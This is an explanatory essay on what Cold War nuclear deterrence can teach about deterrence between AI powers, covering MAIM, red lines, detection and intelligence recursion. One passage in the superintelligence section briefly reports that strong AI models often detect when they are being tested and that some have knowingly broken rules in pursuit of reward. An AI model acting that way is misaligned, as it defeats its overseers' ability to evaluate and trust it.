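# What nuclear deterrence can and cannot teach about deterrence between AI powers

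## What is nuclear deterrence, and what would AI deterrence be?

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by convincing it that the act would fail or do it more harm than good. Nuclear deterrence is the best-known form. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to ruin the other, and between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s strategists worked out most of the theory of when nuclear threats keep the peace. In the 2020s, other writers have used that theory to ask how rival states, especially the United States and China, might restrain each other's pursuit of very powerful AI. They use "AI deterrence" to mean the use of threats to keep a rival state from developing or using AI in ways that others fear.

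### Threats between two countries

Defence reduces an enemy's capability to do harm, whereas deterrence works on the enemy's intentions. Yamashita quotes the American political scientist Glenn Snyder on this distinction in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. A minefield that an army doesn't know about, for example, will stop the army but won't discourage it from setting out. To deter a rival, a state therefore needs the means to carry out its threat and the will to use them, and the rival has to know about both.

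Snyder also distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment, a distinction that *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on strategies of denial, traces to his 1961 work. Suppose one country, Southland, holds an island that another, Northland, wants. Southland can fortify the beaches until an invasion looks hopeless. This is deterrence by denial, which threatens that the act will fail. Or Southland can leave the beaches undefended and promise to bomb Northland's cities if the island falls. This is deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm after the act.

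Yamashita gives a formula, from the political scientist Alexander George, for when a threat should work:

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the defender responds, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the damage from the response and B is the benefit of attacking, all as the attacker sees them. Suppose Northland values the island at 20, puts its costs at 10 and expects another 90 in damage if Southland bombs its cities. Under the formula, deterrence then requires p to exceed B/(B + C + R), which is 20/120, or one in six. If Northland instead faces fortified beaches, the expected damage might be only 10, and p must exceed 20/40, or one in two. Denial can usually meet this higher threshold, because nobody doubts that soldiers will fire on an invasion. Punishment may not meet even the lower threshold. Yamashita rates its probability as generally low, since a defender that bombs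 cities must expect its own to be bombed, and the attacker also finds the damage harder to estimate.

The formula is rough. It assumes that an attacker that suffers a response gains nothing, which fits denial better than punishment, because Northland might lose its cities and still hold the island. In that case the expected damage has to outweigh the whole of B, and the threshold rises from one in six to one in five. Snyder thought that no sharp line divides punishment from denial, and an invader defeated on the beaches does suffer losses as well as failing to take the island.

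If both countries have nuclear weapons but Southland keeps all its bombers at two airfields, Northland might destroy them in a first strike (an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces) and then take the island with little to fear. Southland can guard against this by keeping part of its force where Northland cannot find it, such as on submarines. Retaliation by the forces that survive is called a second strike. When both countries can be sure of having a second strike, each can destroy the other's society even after being struck first. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD, a name that the strategist Donald Brennan coined in 1962 to mock it.

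Under MAD, even a missile shield can be a threat. If Southland had one, it could strike first and then block Northland's weakened reply, so Northland would have good reason to fear it. The economist Thomas Schelling concluded that good weapons threaten an enemy's society but are useless against its forces, while weapons that can disarm the enemy are bad because they give an advantage to the side that strikes first. Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more arms.

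Without stability, governments may be tempted to strike first for two different reasons. If Southland sees Northland fuelling its missiles and fires at once, its attack is preemptive, meaning that it forestalls a blow Southland believes is imminent. If Northland learns that Southland will have submarines in five years and strikes now, while it still can, its attack is preventive, meaning that it stops a danger Northland expects later.

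Two more ideas from Cold War theory bear on AI. The stability–instability paradox is the claim that once deterrence has made all-out war very unlikely, smaller conflicts become more likely, because neither side believes the other will risk annihilation over a minor territorial dispute. The nuclear taboo is the norm that makes first use of nuclear weapons seem unthinkable as well as unwise. A government that accepted this norm would not use them first even if it expected no retaliation.

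### Superintelligence and the race for it

AI deterrence is chiefly meant to prevent a bid for superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Many writers place a lower milestone before superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

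The distance between the two could be short because of an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and an owner who makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. At that rate, a six-month head start would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

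The copies need compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, and they cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard tests. A rival can also threaten compute, because data centres have fixed locations.

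Rivals fear that this process will end in a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. That fear might itself cause a preventive war. To reduce this danger, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that a state approaching such a lead give its rivals reason to believe it will not trample them.

Superintelligence does not exist in late 2026, but AI already helps to build AI. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, now play a crucial role in AI engineering. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that this is arguably the start of a self-reinforcing cycle. It is not recursive self-improvement, in which AI would do the research without any people. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people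 at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade, and a few think it already exists. Developers have imperfect control over their systems. The strongest models can often tell when someone is testing them, and some have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward. President Trump says that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

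### Two things called AI deterrence

In April 2026 Palantir, an American company that makes software for armies and intelligence agencies, posted on the social network X a 22-point summary of its chief executive's book. "The atomic age is ending", the company wrote, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir also argued that AI will be the basis of the next era of deterrence, and that American technology firms must therefore build AI weapons. Deterrence in this sense means preventing an ordinary attack by threatening to respond with AI-enabled forces.

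In the other sense, which is the one used from here on, deterrence aims to prevent the rival's AI program itself, and the threat may be anything from economic sanctions to a missile strike. Confusing the two senses leads to mistakes, because a state could have excellent AI weapons and no way to stop a rival's research, or the reverse.

"AI deterrence" can also mean using threats to protect an AI program. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, calls for a "national AI deterrence strategy" by which the United States would commit itself to responses such as sanctions if another state stole its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or attacked its AI infrastructure. That aim is compatible with deterring a war, but it is hard to reconcile with threats against AI programs, because if every state fully deterred sabotage of its own AI, no state could credibly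 threaten to sabotage another's.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring rivals by threatening their AI programs is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025. They argue that a state racing to superintelligence threatens the survival of other states. If it loses control of the superintelligence, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. They therefore expect superpowers to threaten to disable the project of any one of them that pulls far ahead. The means would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. In Snyder's terms, most of this is denial, because the threat is to make the bid fail. Threats against assets other than AI are closer to punishment.

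Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default. They argue that sabotage is relatively easy and protecting against it is slow and expensive, so a state that seeks dominance has to assume that rivals will stop it before it succeeds. In their view, no treaty is necessary as long as states recognise this.

MAIM resembles MAD in that mutual vulnerability restrains both sides and has to be maintained. In 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that each stayed open to retaliation. MAIM would likewise call for understandings not to fortify data centres, for building them far from cities, and for inspections to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from everyday commercial AI. It would exist alongside MAD. Critics object that MAIM threatens to attack a state that has not attacked anyone, whereas MAD threatens retaliation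 for an attack.

The claim that MAIM is already the default is the weakest part of this argument. If their technical judgements hold, Hendrycks and colleagues show that AI projects are vulnerable. But deterrence also requires the people in charge of those projects to expect an attack, just as a minefield deters only people who know about it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote that earlier paper, add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself describes several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" under way with superintelligence as their eventual aim. These projects are hard to reconcile with a threat that already deters,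 unless rivals think they are still too far from the goal to be worth stopping. China's apparent lack of interest in a race is also poor evidence that the threat works, since a state that isn't trying to race doesn't need to be deterred from racing.

### What the analogy is for

MAIM is one example of a wider habit of drawing on nuclear history and ideas to think about AI. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works on AI risk or governance that draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions, and found 43. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) sorts them into four areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation at home. She finds that writers use the analogy for several purposes, few of which amount to copying a nuclear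 policy.

Nuclear strategists developed a detailed language of deterrence and stability, which writers on AI can use to state exactly where their own case differs from the nuclear one. Hatz's first example of this is MAIM. Another is a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), who combined the fear of falling behind in a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. They found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

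The analogy can also help show how an AI agreement might fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The analogy also widens the range of policies people will consider. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt in person, and that history makes it easier to discuss an international monopoly over AI chips without seeming naive.

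Hatz argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Some common ground is enough, and a warning may depend on the differences, because it is useful to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why.

She is answering the many critics who say that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much for the comparison to help. She lists their reasons: AI is a general-purpose technology, not a kind of weapon; it consists largely of software, which inspectors struggle to detect; private companies lead its development; it changes fast and unpredictably; and experts disagree about its risks, whereas few people disagreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Rendall and colleagues make a related point about the balance of power. AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two rivals can each conclude that they are ahead. In the October podcast episode *The Limits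 of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, the nuclear-policy scholars LaRoche and Panda (2026) considered what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach about AI, and concluded that governing AI at home is more urgent, and harder, than building international frameworks.

Hatz is persuasive about the uses of the analogy she describes, but her selection method favours them. She excluded works that don't engage closely with a nuclear case and works that make no recommendations for AI, so her sample was less likely to include authors who had considered the comparison and dropped it.

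Some authors draw stronger conclusions from the analogy than Hatz defends. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy "a satisfactory template for AI arms control". It describes how a secure second strike led to the treaties that limited missiles, then substitutes AI for nuclear weapons. The substitution works only if AI has some equivalent of the second strike. Similarly, the claim that MAIM is already the default uses the Cold War to predict how governments will behave, so it can be trusted only to the extent that the causes of restraint then are also present now.

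Those causes are hard to establish. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose study of early attempts at nuclear control is among the 43 works, warn that the nuclear record is a sample of one. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about history in general, since nobody can rerun it with one thing changed.

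## How well did nuclear deterrence work, and how long did it take to form?

Nuclear deterrence looks like a success, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is usually credited to mutual vulnerability, but the United States and the Soviet Union became vulnerable to each other only in the 1960s, and began to treat this as something they would have to live with only around 1970. They came close to nuclear war before then.

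### From monopoly to stalemate

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but few bombs. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (1993), it had 2 warheads in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Stalin, who had none, blockaded West Berlin in 1948 anyway. Some Americans called for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman did not start one, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

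Both countries then built thousands of warheads. The later American figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Moscow has released very little data, so the Soviet figures are outside estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* and Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio |
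|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 to 1, American lead |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 7.7 to 1, American lead |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 1.4 to 1, American lead |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 1.7 to 1, Soviet lead |

The Soviet Union made a nuclear war unwinnable without catching up with the United States. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) collects summaries of reports by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group under the National Security Council that estimated each year, from the mid-1950s, how a war would turn out. In 1958 the group imagined a Soviet attack that killed 50 million of 179 million Americans, and an American reply that killed 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China within a month. It still concluded that the "balance of strength" would favour the United States. As late as 1962 it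 expected American forces to remain superior. In 1963 it found no advantage for either side, even if the United States struck first, and President Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

The United States then had 28,133 warheads to the Soviet Union's estimated 4,238, a lead of more than six to one. The lead gave it little advantage, because the Soviet weapons that survived an American attack could still have wrecked the United States. Another group of American analysts had foreseen this in early 1961. They expected both powers to keep a retaliatory force that "cannot be neutralized by the other side without a major technological breakthrough", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. People who worry about a rival's superintelligence fear that it would be such a breakthrough.

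Engineers and diplomats created some of this stability. The US Navy sent its first ballistic-missile submarine on patrol in 1960, and the Soviet navy had comparable boats by the end of the decade. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours, so their governments set up a direct line in 1963. Talks on limiting long-range weapons began in 1969 and led to a freeze on missile launchers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

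The United States and the Soviet Union also competed through arms talks. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the arms-reduction talks of the 1980s and early 1990s, each invoked strategic stability to justify limits that favored it. The treaty they signed in 1991 reflected the American view of stability, and the nuclear balance shifted in favor of the United States.

### Near misses and eighty quiet years

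Nuclear weapons have come close to being used about a dozen times since the Second World War, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. The evidence is better for some of these episodes than for others.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. The destroyers' crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. American naval records document the pursuit, but accounts of what happened on board rely on memory. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled decades later that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. He said another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm the captain. Other Soviet veterans have disputed how far the captain went.

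On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system signalled five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Soviet investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Historians know of Petrov's role mainly from his own interviews and from his former commander, who described the incident in the 1990s. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody can say how close the alarm came to starting a war.

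A false alarm in the United States in November 1979 is better documented. Data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and for several minutes American officers saw a massive Soviet attack on their screens. Fighter aircraft took off before satellite and radar checks showed that nothing was coming.

A person or a second sensor caught the error each time, but this gives little reason to trust deterrence. Any list of near misses will show the same pattern, because an error that nobody caught might have started a war and would not be on the list.

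Eighty years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the risk of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years is (1 − p)^80, which is about 45% even when p is 1%. Mutual vulnerability between two hostile superpowers also lasted for only about 28 of those years, from 1963, when Kennedy concluded that it existed, to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991.

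| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of 28 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 97% |
| 1% | 45% | 75% |
| 3% | 9% | 43% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war are evidence against a yearly risk of 3%, but only weak evidence against 1%, because at that risk the world would still have avoided nuclear war almost half the time. Suppose someone starts out thinking the three risks in the table are equally likely. After 80 years without a nuclear war, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence) gives a 63% chance that the yearly risk is 0.1%, a 31% chance that it is 1% and a 6% chance that it is 3%. Averaged over these three risks, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 80 years is still 27%. The 28 years of superpower stalemate are even weaker evidence, since even a yearly risk of 3% would leave a 43% chance of getting through them without a nuclear war.

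The calculation treats every year alike, though 1962 was surely more dangerous than 1995. It also leaves out near misses, which are a reason to estimate a higher risk than a count of quiet years would give.

### Did secure retaliation end the competition?

Scholars also disagree about whether nuclear weapons did anything more than prevent a major war. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, they transformed world politics. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a discussion among historians and political scientists, associates this theory with Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser. Its premise is that neither side can win a war once both have a secure second strike. More warheads wouldn't change that, so an arms race would be pointless. Allies and distant territory would matter less to a country's safety. Crises should also be rare, because the side defending what it already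 has usually cares more than the challenger and will run greater risks.

The superpowers kept competing even when nuclear stalemate should have ended the arms race. Green's *The Revolution that Failed* examines American policy from 1969 to 1979. During that decade, the United States bought weapons that could destroy much of the Soviet arsenal, made occasional efforts to defend its cities and planned for a long nuclear war. Ten years of arms talks achieved little more than very high limits on the number of weapons.

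Supporters of the theory reply that military services and hawkish politicians pushed American leaders to acquire weapons the country did not need. Green thinks the leaders had strategic reasons, because the balance was delicate enough that a technical advance might have given one side an edge, or led it to believe it had one. Lieber and Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, also ask why rivalry stayed so intense. According to a review from Air University Press, they argue that stalemate is hard to achieve and doesn't necessarily last.

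Fear of losing the stalemate could keep the race going even when the danger was not real. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how the United States felt increasingly vulnerable as the Soviet Union modernised its missiles in the 1970s, and began a massive build-up largely in response. As the title indicates, Podvig thinks the American fear was mistaken.

The Arms Control Association's review of Green's *The Revolution That Failed* objects that he gives second place to the most important fact, that the Cold War ended without a major war. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but it does not show that the whole theory is right. Green accepts that the peace happened but points out that it also fits other explanations, such as the stability of a world with only two great powers, or growing economic ties. The theory does best on its prediction of peace, which the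 record can hardly test, and worst on its prediction that arms races would end, which plenty of evidence contradicts.

The failed prediction matters for MAIM because MAIM is meant to stop a state from building superintelligence, and mutual deterrence between the superpowers never prevented anything comparable. Nuclear threats may have stopped the superpowers from using their weapons, but they did not stop them from building more. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) reports that the world total peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

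### Would AI rivals have time to learn?

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, doubts that AI rivals would have as long to learn as the nuclear powers did. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, he writes that Cold War stability came after "a long gestation period" for ideas such as MAD and a great deal of diplomacy, including direct contact between the two militaries. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might feel that it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. Brundage wants states to agree on safety standards, and on ways to check them, before a crisis, rather than after one, as the nuclear powers did with their hotline.

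The US-Soviet hotline was set up 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. If AI research sped up tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, 14 years of technical progress would take about 17 months, but diplomats might not work any faster.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Almost two years later, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reported that the nuclear-armed states had still not held sustained discussions on how to put that principle into practice.

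The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of speed in the same RAND collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Her nuclear example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If she is right, the years that Brundage counts as time to learn were also dangerous, and a quicker transition would shorten the danger. If the risk of war were 3% a year, for instance, the chance of war would be about 40% over 17 years and 6% over two.

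That arithmetic works only if going faster does not raise the yearly risk, and Brundage argues that going faster does raise it. Kreps also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress from evidence such as published test results and the scale of training, which is a strong assumption about rivals in a race. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would give AI rivals about as long as the superpowers had. But Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

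James Fearon, a political scientist also writing in the collection, gives a different reason to doubt that the strategic situation would change so quickly. He argues that even a state with AGI would find it extremely hard to escape its vulnerability to existing nuclear arsenals. In that case, AI rivals would start with a deterrent that the superpowers took years to build. Still, Fearon allows that a faster arrival of AGI could plausibly be more destabilising, because governments might panic.

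AI rivals can also borrow ideas that Cold War strategists had to invent, such as the second strike. This would save some time, but governments were often slow to act on ideas they already had. American analysts described the nuclear stalemate early in 1961, but the superpowers only set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to limit missiles in 1972. At the end of the 1970s, the United States was still buying weapons to escape the stalemate.

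## Does it matter that AI is a production process and not a weapon?

Unlike nuclear deterrence between the superpowers, AI deterrence would have to stop a rival from building, or continuing to improve, a system that could itself produce weapons, medicines and software. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as more than a new weapon because it would be "a way to fast-track all future military innovation".

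### Forbidding an act and forbidding work

A nuclear attack is an event that a state can refrain from by doing nothing. AI research goes on every working day, and most of it has harmless uses. To refrain from building superintelligence, a state would have to limit that research for years. Schelling called threats that aim to make a rival do something, such as stop what it is already doing, "compellence", and he thought this generally harder than deterrence. A government that shuts down a program visibly gives in, whereas one that has not acted can say it never meant to.

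AI deterrence is more like governments' attempts to stop each other's nuclear programs than like MAD. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, likens it to American action against Iran's nuclear development and says it is unhelpful to judge MAIM by the assumptions of MAD. That is fair, but it also means that eighty years without nuclear war are little evidence that MAIM would work. Threats meant to keep a state from acquiring nuclear weapons have a worse record. Most countries never sought the bomb, but Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built one despite pressure from stronger states.

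Nuclear capability also grows gradually. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but Burr (2009) notes that it had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. Uranium enrichment is gradual too. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope that bombs need, and weapons typically use about 90%, but a state that has reached 20% has already done roughly nine-tenths of the work. A nuclear program does have a physical threshold near the end, because a device either produces a nuclear explosion or doesn't. AI seems to lack such a threshold, since nobody knows of a comparable point at which an AI system becomes superintelligent.

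### What the air samples showed in 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan towards Alaska, carrying paper filters to catch radioactive debris. One filter gave 85 counts a minute, 35 above the threshold for an alert, according to Northrup and Rock's account in the CIA's classified journal. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Further flights, British air samples and radioactive rainwater confirmed the finding, and chemists worked out that the bomb had used plutonium. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

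Superintelligence would leave no debris for a rival to detect, as the first Soviet nuclear test did in 1949. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, argues in a 2025 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that neither side is likely to know when a rival has crossed the threshold, or when a loop of self-improvement has begun. He expects people to recognise superintelligence slowly and to argue over whether a given system counts. Even in 1949, some senior American officials would not believe the Soviets had a bomb until they had seen more intelligence.

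Rehman's contrast is sound, but the filters detected a bomb the Soviets had already built and tested. That was enough for deterring use, since Washington learned within weeks that its monopoly was over. It could not have helped prevent acquisition, which requires a state to follow a rival's work before it succeeds, and American intelligence had failed to do that. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in 1947 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led its weapons laboratory, both thought the Soviets were a decade away from a bomb. CIA analysts thought mid-1953 the most probable date, and repeated this estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

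Burr writes that CIA agents had obtained details of a purified calcium, made in Soviet-occupied Germany, that helps to extract uranium metal from ore, but that the agency's analysts failed to consider them. MAIM would depend on early clues like these, because detecting superintelligence once it existed would be too late to prevent it.

### Where could a red line go?

AI development has no natural threshold, so states that want to deter rivals from building superintelligence have to choose a red line, the point at which they would carry out their threat. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion, because they consider it the most likely way for one state to turn a lead of a few months into superintelligence. They write that disrupting a large one in a rival state "would clearly be warranted".

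In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that a red line at recursion may come too late. He wants a line that a rival must cross to reach the forbidden goal, and that other states can monitor and explain clearly. A recursion might happen too fast for anyone to notice and respond. The line also invites "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Progress in AI is general, so a model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training.

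A simple calculation shows how much could happen before a rival crossed the line. Suppose AI systems work 100 times as fast as people, the pace that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, and that people keep a share h of the work, measured by how long it used to take. If each step has to wait for the one before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/100)

| Share of work left to people | Speed-up | Time for ten years' progress |
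|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 years |
| 50% | 2 | 5 years |
| 10% | 9 | 13 months |
| None | 100 | 5 weeks |

A state where people still do a tenth of the research has not crossed the line into full autonomy, yet its research is already moving almost as fast as in the tenfold case that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. This supports Abecassis. But full autonomy also seems to be more than an arbitrary point on a slope, because in the table, removing the last tenth of human work multiplies the speed by another eleven. The jump would be smaller in practice, since experiments take computing time however fast the researchers think.

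Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, courts enforce laws that demand "reasonable" conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a line as vague as "AGI" would fail. They want governments to begin with a loose line and sharpen it through continuing talks. If the talks fail, they suggest, governments could use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

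Their cyberattack example is less helpful than it looks. People who black out a country know they have attacked it, and so do their victims. The uncertainty is about how much damage would bring a nuclear response. In Abecassis's example, Taiwan, the United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond to a Chinese invasion, but the invasion itself would be obvious. With AI, governments might disagree about whether the forbidden act had happened, and even the company doing the research might not be sure. A vague line could still make a cautious government stay well short of it, but would do little to calm a government that suspected its rival had already crossed it.

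Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will eventually allow earlier and more precise lines. Abecassis considers the original proposal circular, because states would obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would rather draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders have some chance of finding these physical facilities, much as they can find a uranium plant. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits, and it would hurt economies that had come to rely on AI.

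### Copies, spies and companies

By Burr's account, stealing nuclear secrets saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Its engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium, whereas a thief with stolen model weights and enough chips can run the model at once, and can also modify it. In one of the studies Hatz reviews, Ord concludes that key ideas would leak from a leading AI project even if it were as secure as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, so rivals would stay close behind. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI companies would need years of extreme effort to keep out a superpower's spies, and would fall behind their competitors in the meantime.

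Theft might make war less likely, because a state that can steal its rival's best model has less to fear from the rival's lead. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. But copying weakens the threat of sabotage. If a developer keeps copies of its model elsewhere, an attack on one data centre may slow the program without ending it.

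Private companies also took part in the nuclear program. DuPont built and ran the American plutonium works at Hanford, and a contractor called Tracerlab analysed the air samples in 1949. But the government was the customer, owned the bombs and decided what to do with them. AI companies choose their own projects, sell to the public and sometimes publish their models for anyone to download. China can threaten the American government, but the managers of an American company may decide when to hand research over to AI. Rehman warns that crucial advances could happen without the government knowing, and that in a crisis a company might hack a foreign rival on its own initiative. Abecassis adds that a government might let its companies push ahead because it feared that stepping in would hurt the country's chance of winning.

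A government can take control of AI companies if it chooses. As Rehman notes, Lincoln nationalised the telegraph network during the American Civil War, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 might let Washington compel AI companies to support its military needs. Until that happens, private leadership makes AI development easier for foreign governments to observe, because commercial offices are easier to spy on than secret laboratories and the heads of AI companies discuss their plans in public, which Stalin's nuclear physicists did not. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how AI could speed up AI research.

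### Would a lead turn into power quickly?

All of this matters less if no state can win through a sudden breakthrough. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, and that such technologies change national power slowly. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he writes that the United States is training for a sprint to AGI when it should prepare for a "diffusion marathon". The country that used AI most widely over several decades would win, even if another country invented the best model.

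Ding's main example is electricity. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) traces its industrial use to inventions of the 1870s and 1880s. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor. In a 2026 South China Morning Post interview, *China vs. USA*, Ding says that American productivity rose only four decades after the first electric dynamo. Armed forces also needed time and a strong electrical industry to benefit from electricity. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its forces never fully benefited from being early.

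If AI follows this pattern, a rival's breakthrough would not be an emergency, because other states would have years to catch up. Destroying a few data centres would also leave most of the rival's strength untouched. By contrast, two atomic bombs changed world politics within days.

So far AI has spread much faster than electricity did. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a Microsoft estimate from November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI. That is about 58 million Americans and 150 million Chinese. Microsoft, which sells AI, says no general-purpose technology has ever spread faster. But the number of users is a poor measure of what they gain, as the early electric factories show. In August 2026 a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*,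 still questioned the assumption that America's success was inevitable. The adoption figures make a forty-year wait look unlikely, but they do not refute Ding's claim that power comes from using a technology well.

How widely a country adopts AI is also a poor measure of the danger that MAIM addresses. A recursion requires AI to spread through only one industry, AI research, which already relies on coding agents. People had to invent the machines that made electricity useful, but a superintelligence might invent many of its own. Ding's argument still applies to how fast a lead in research could become military strength, because people would need time to build factories and test weapons.

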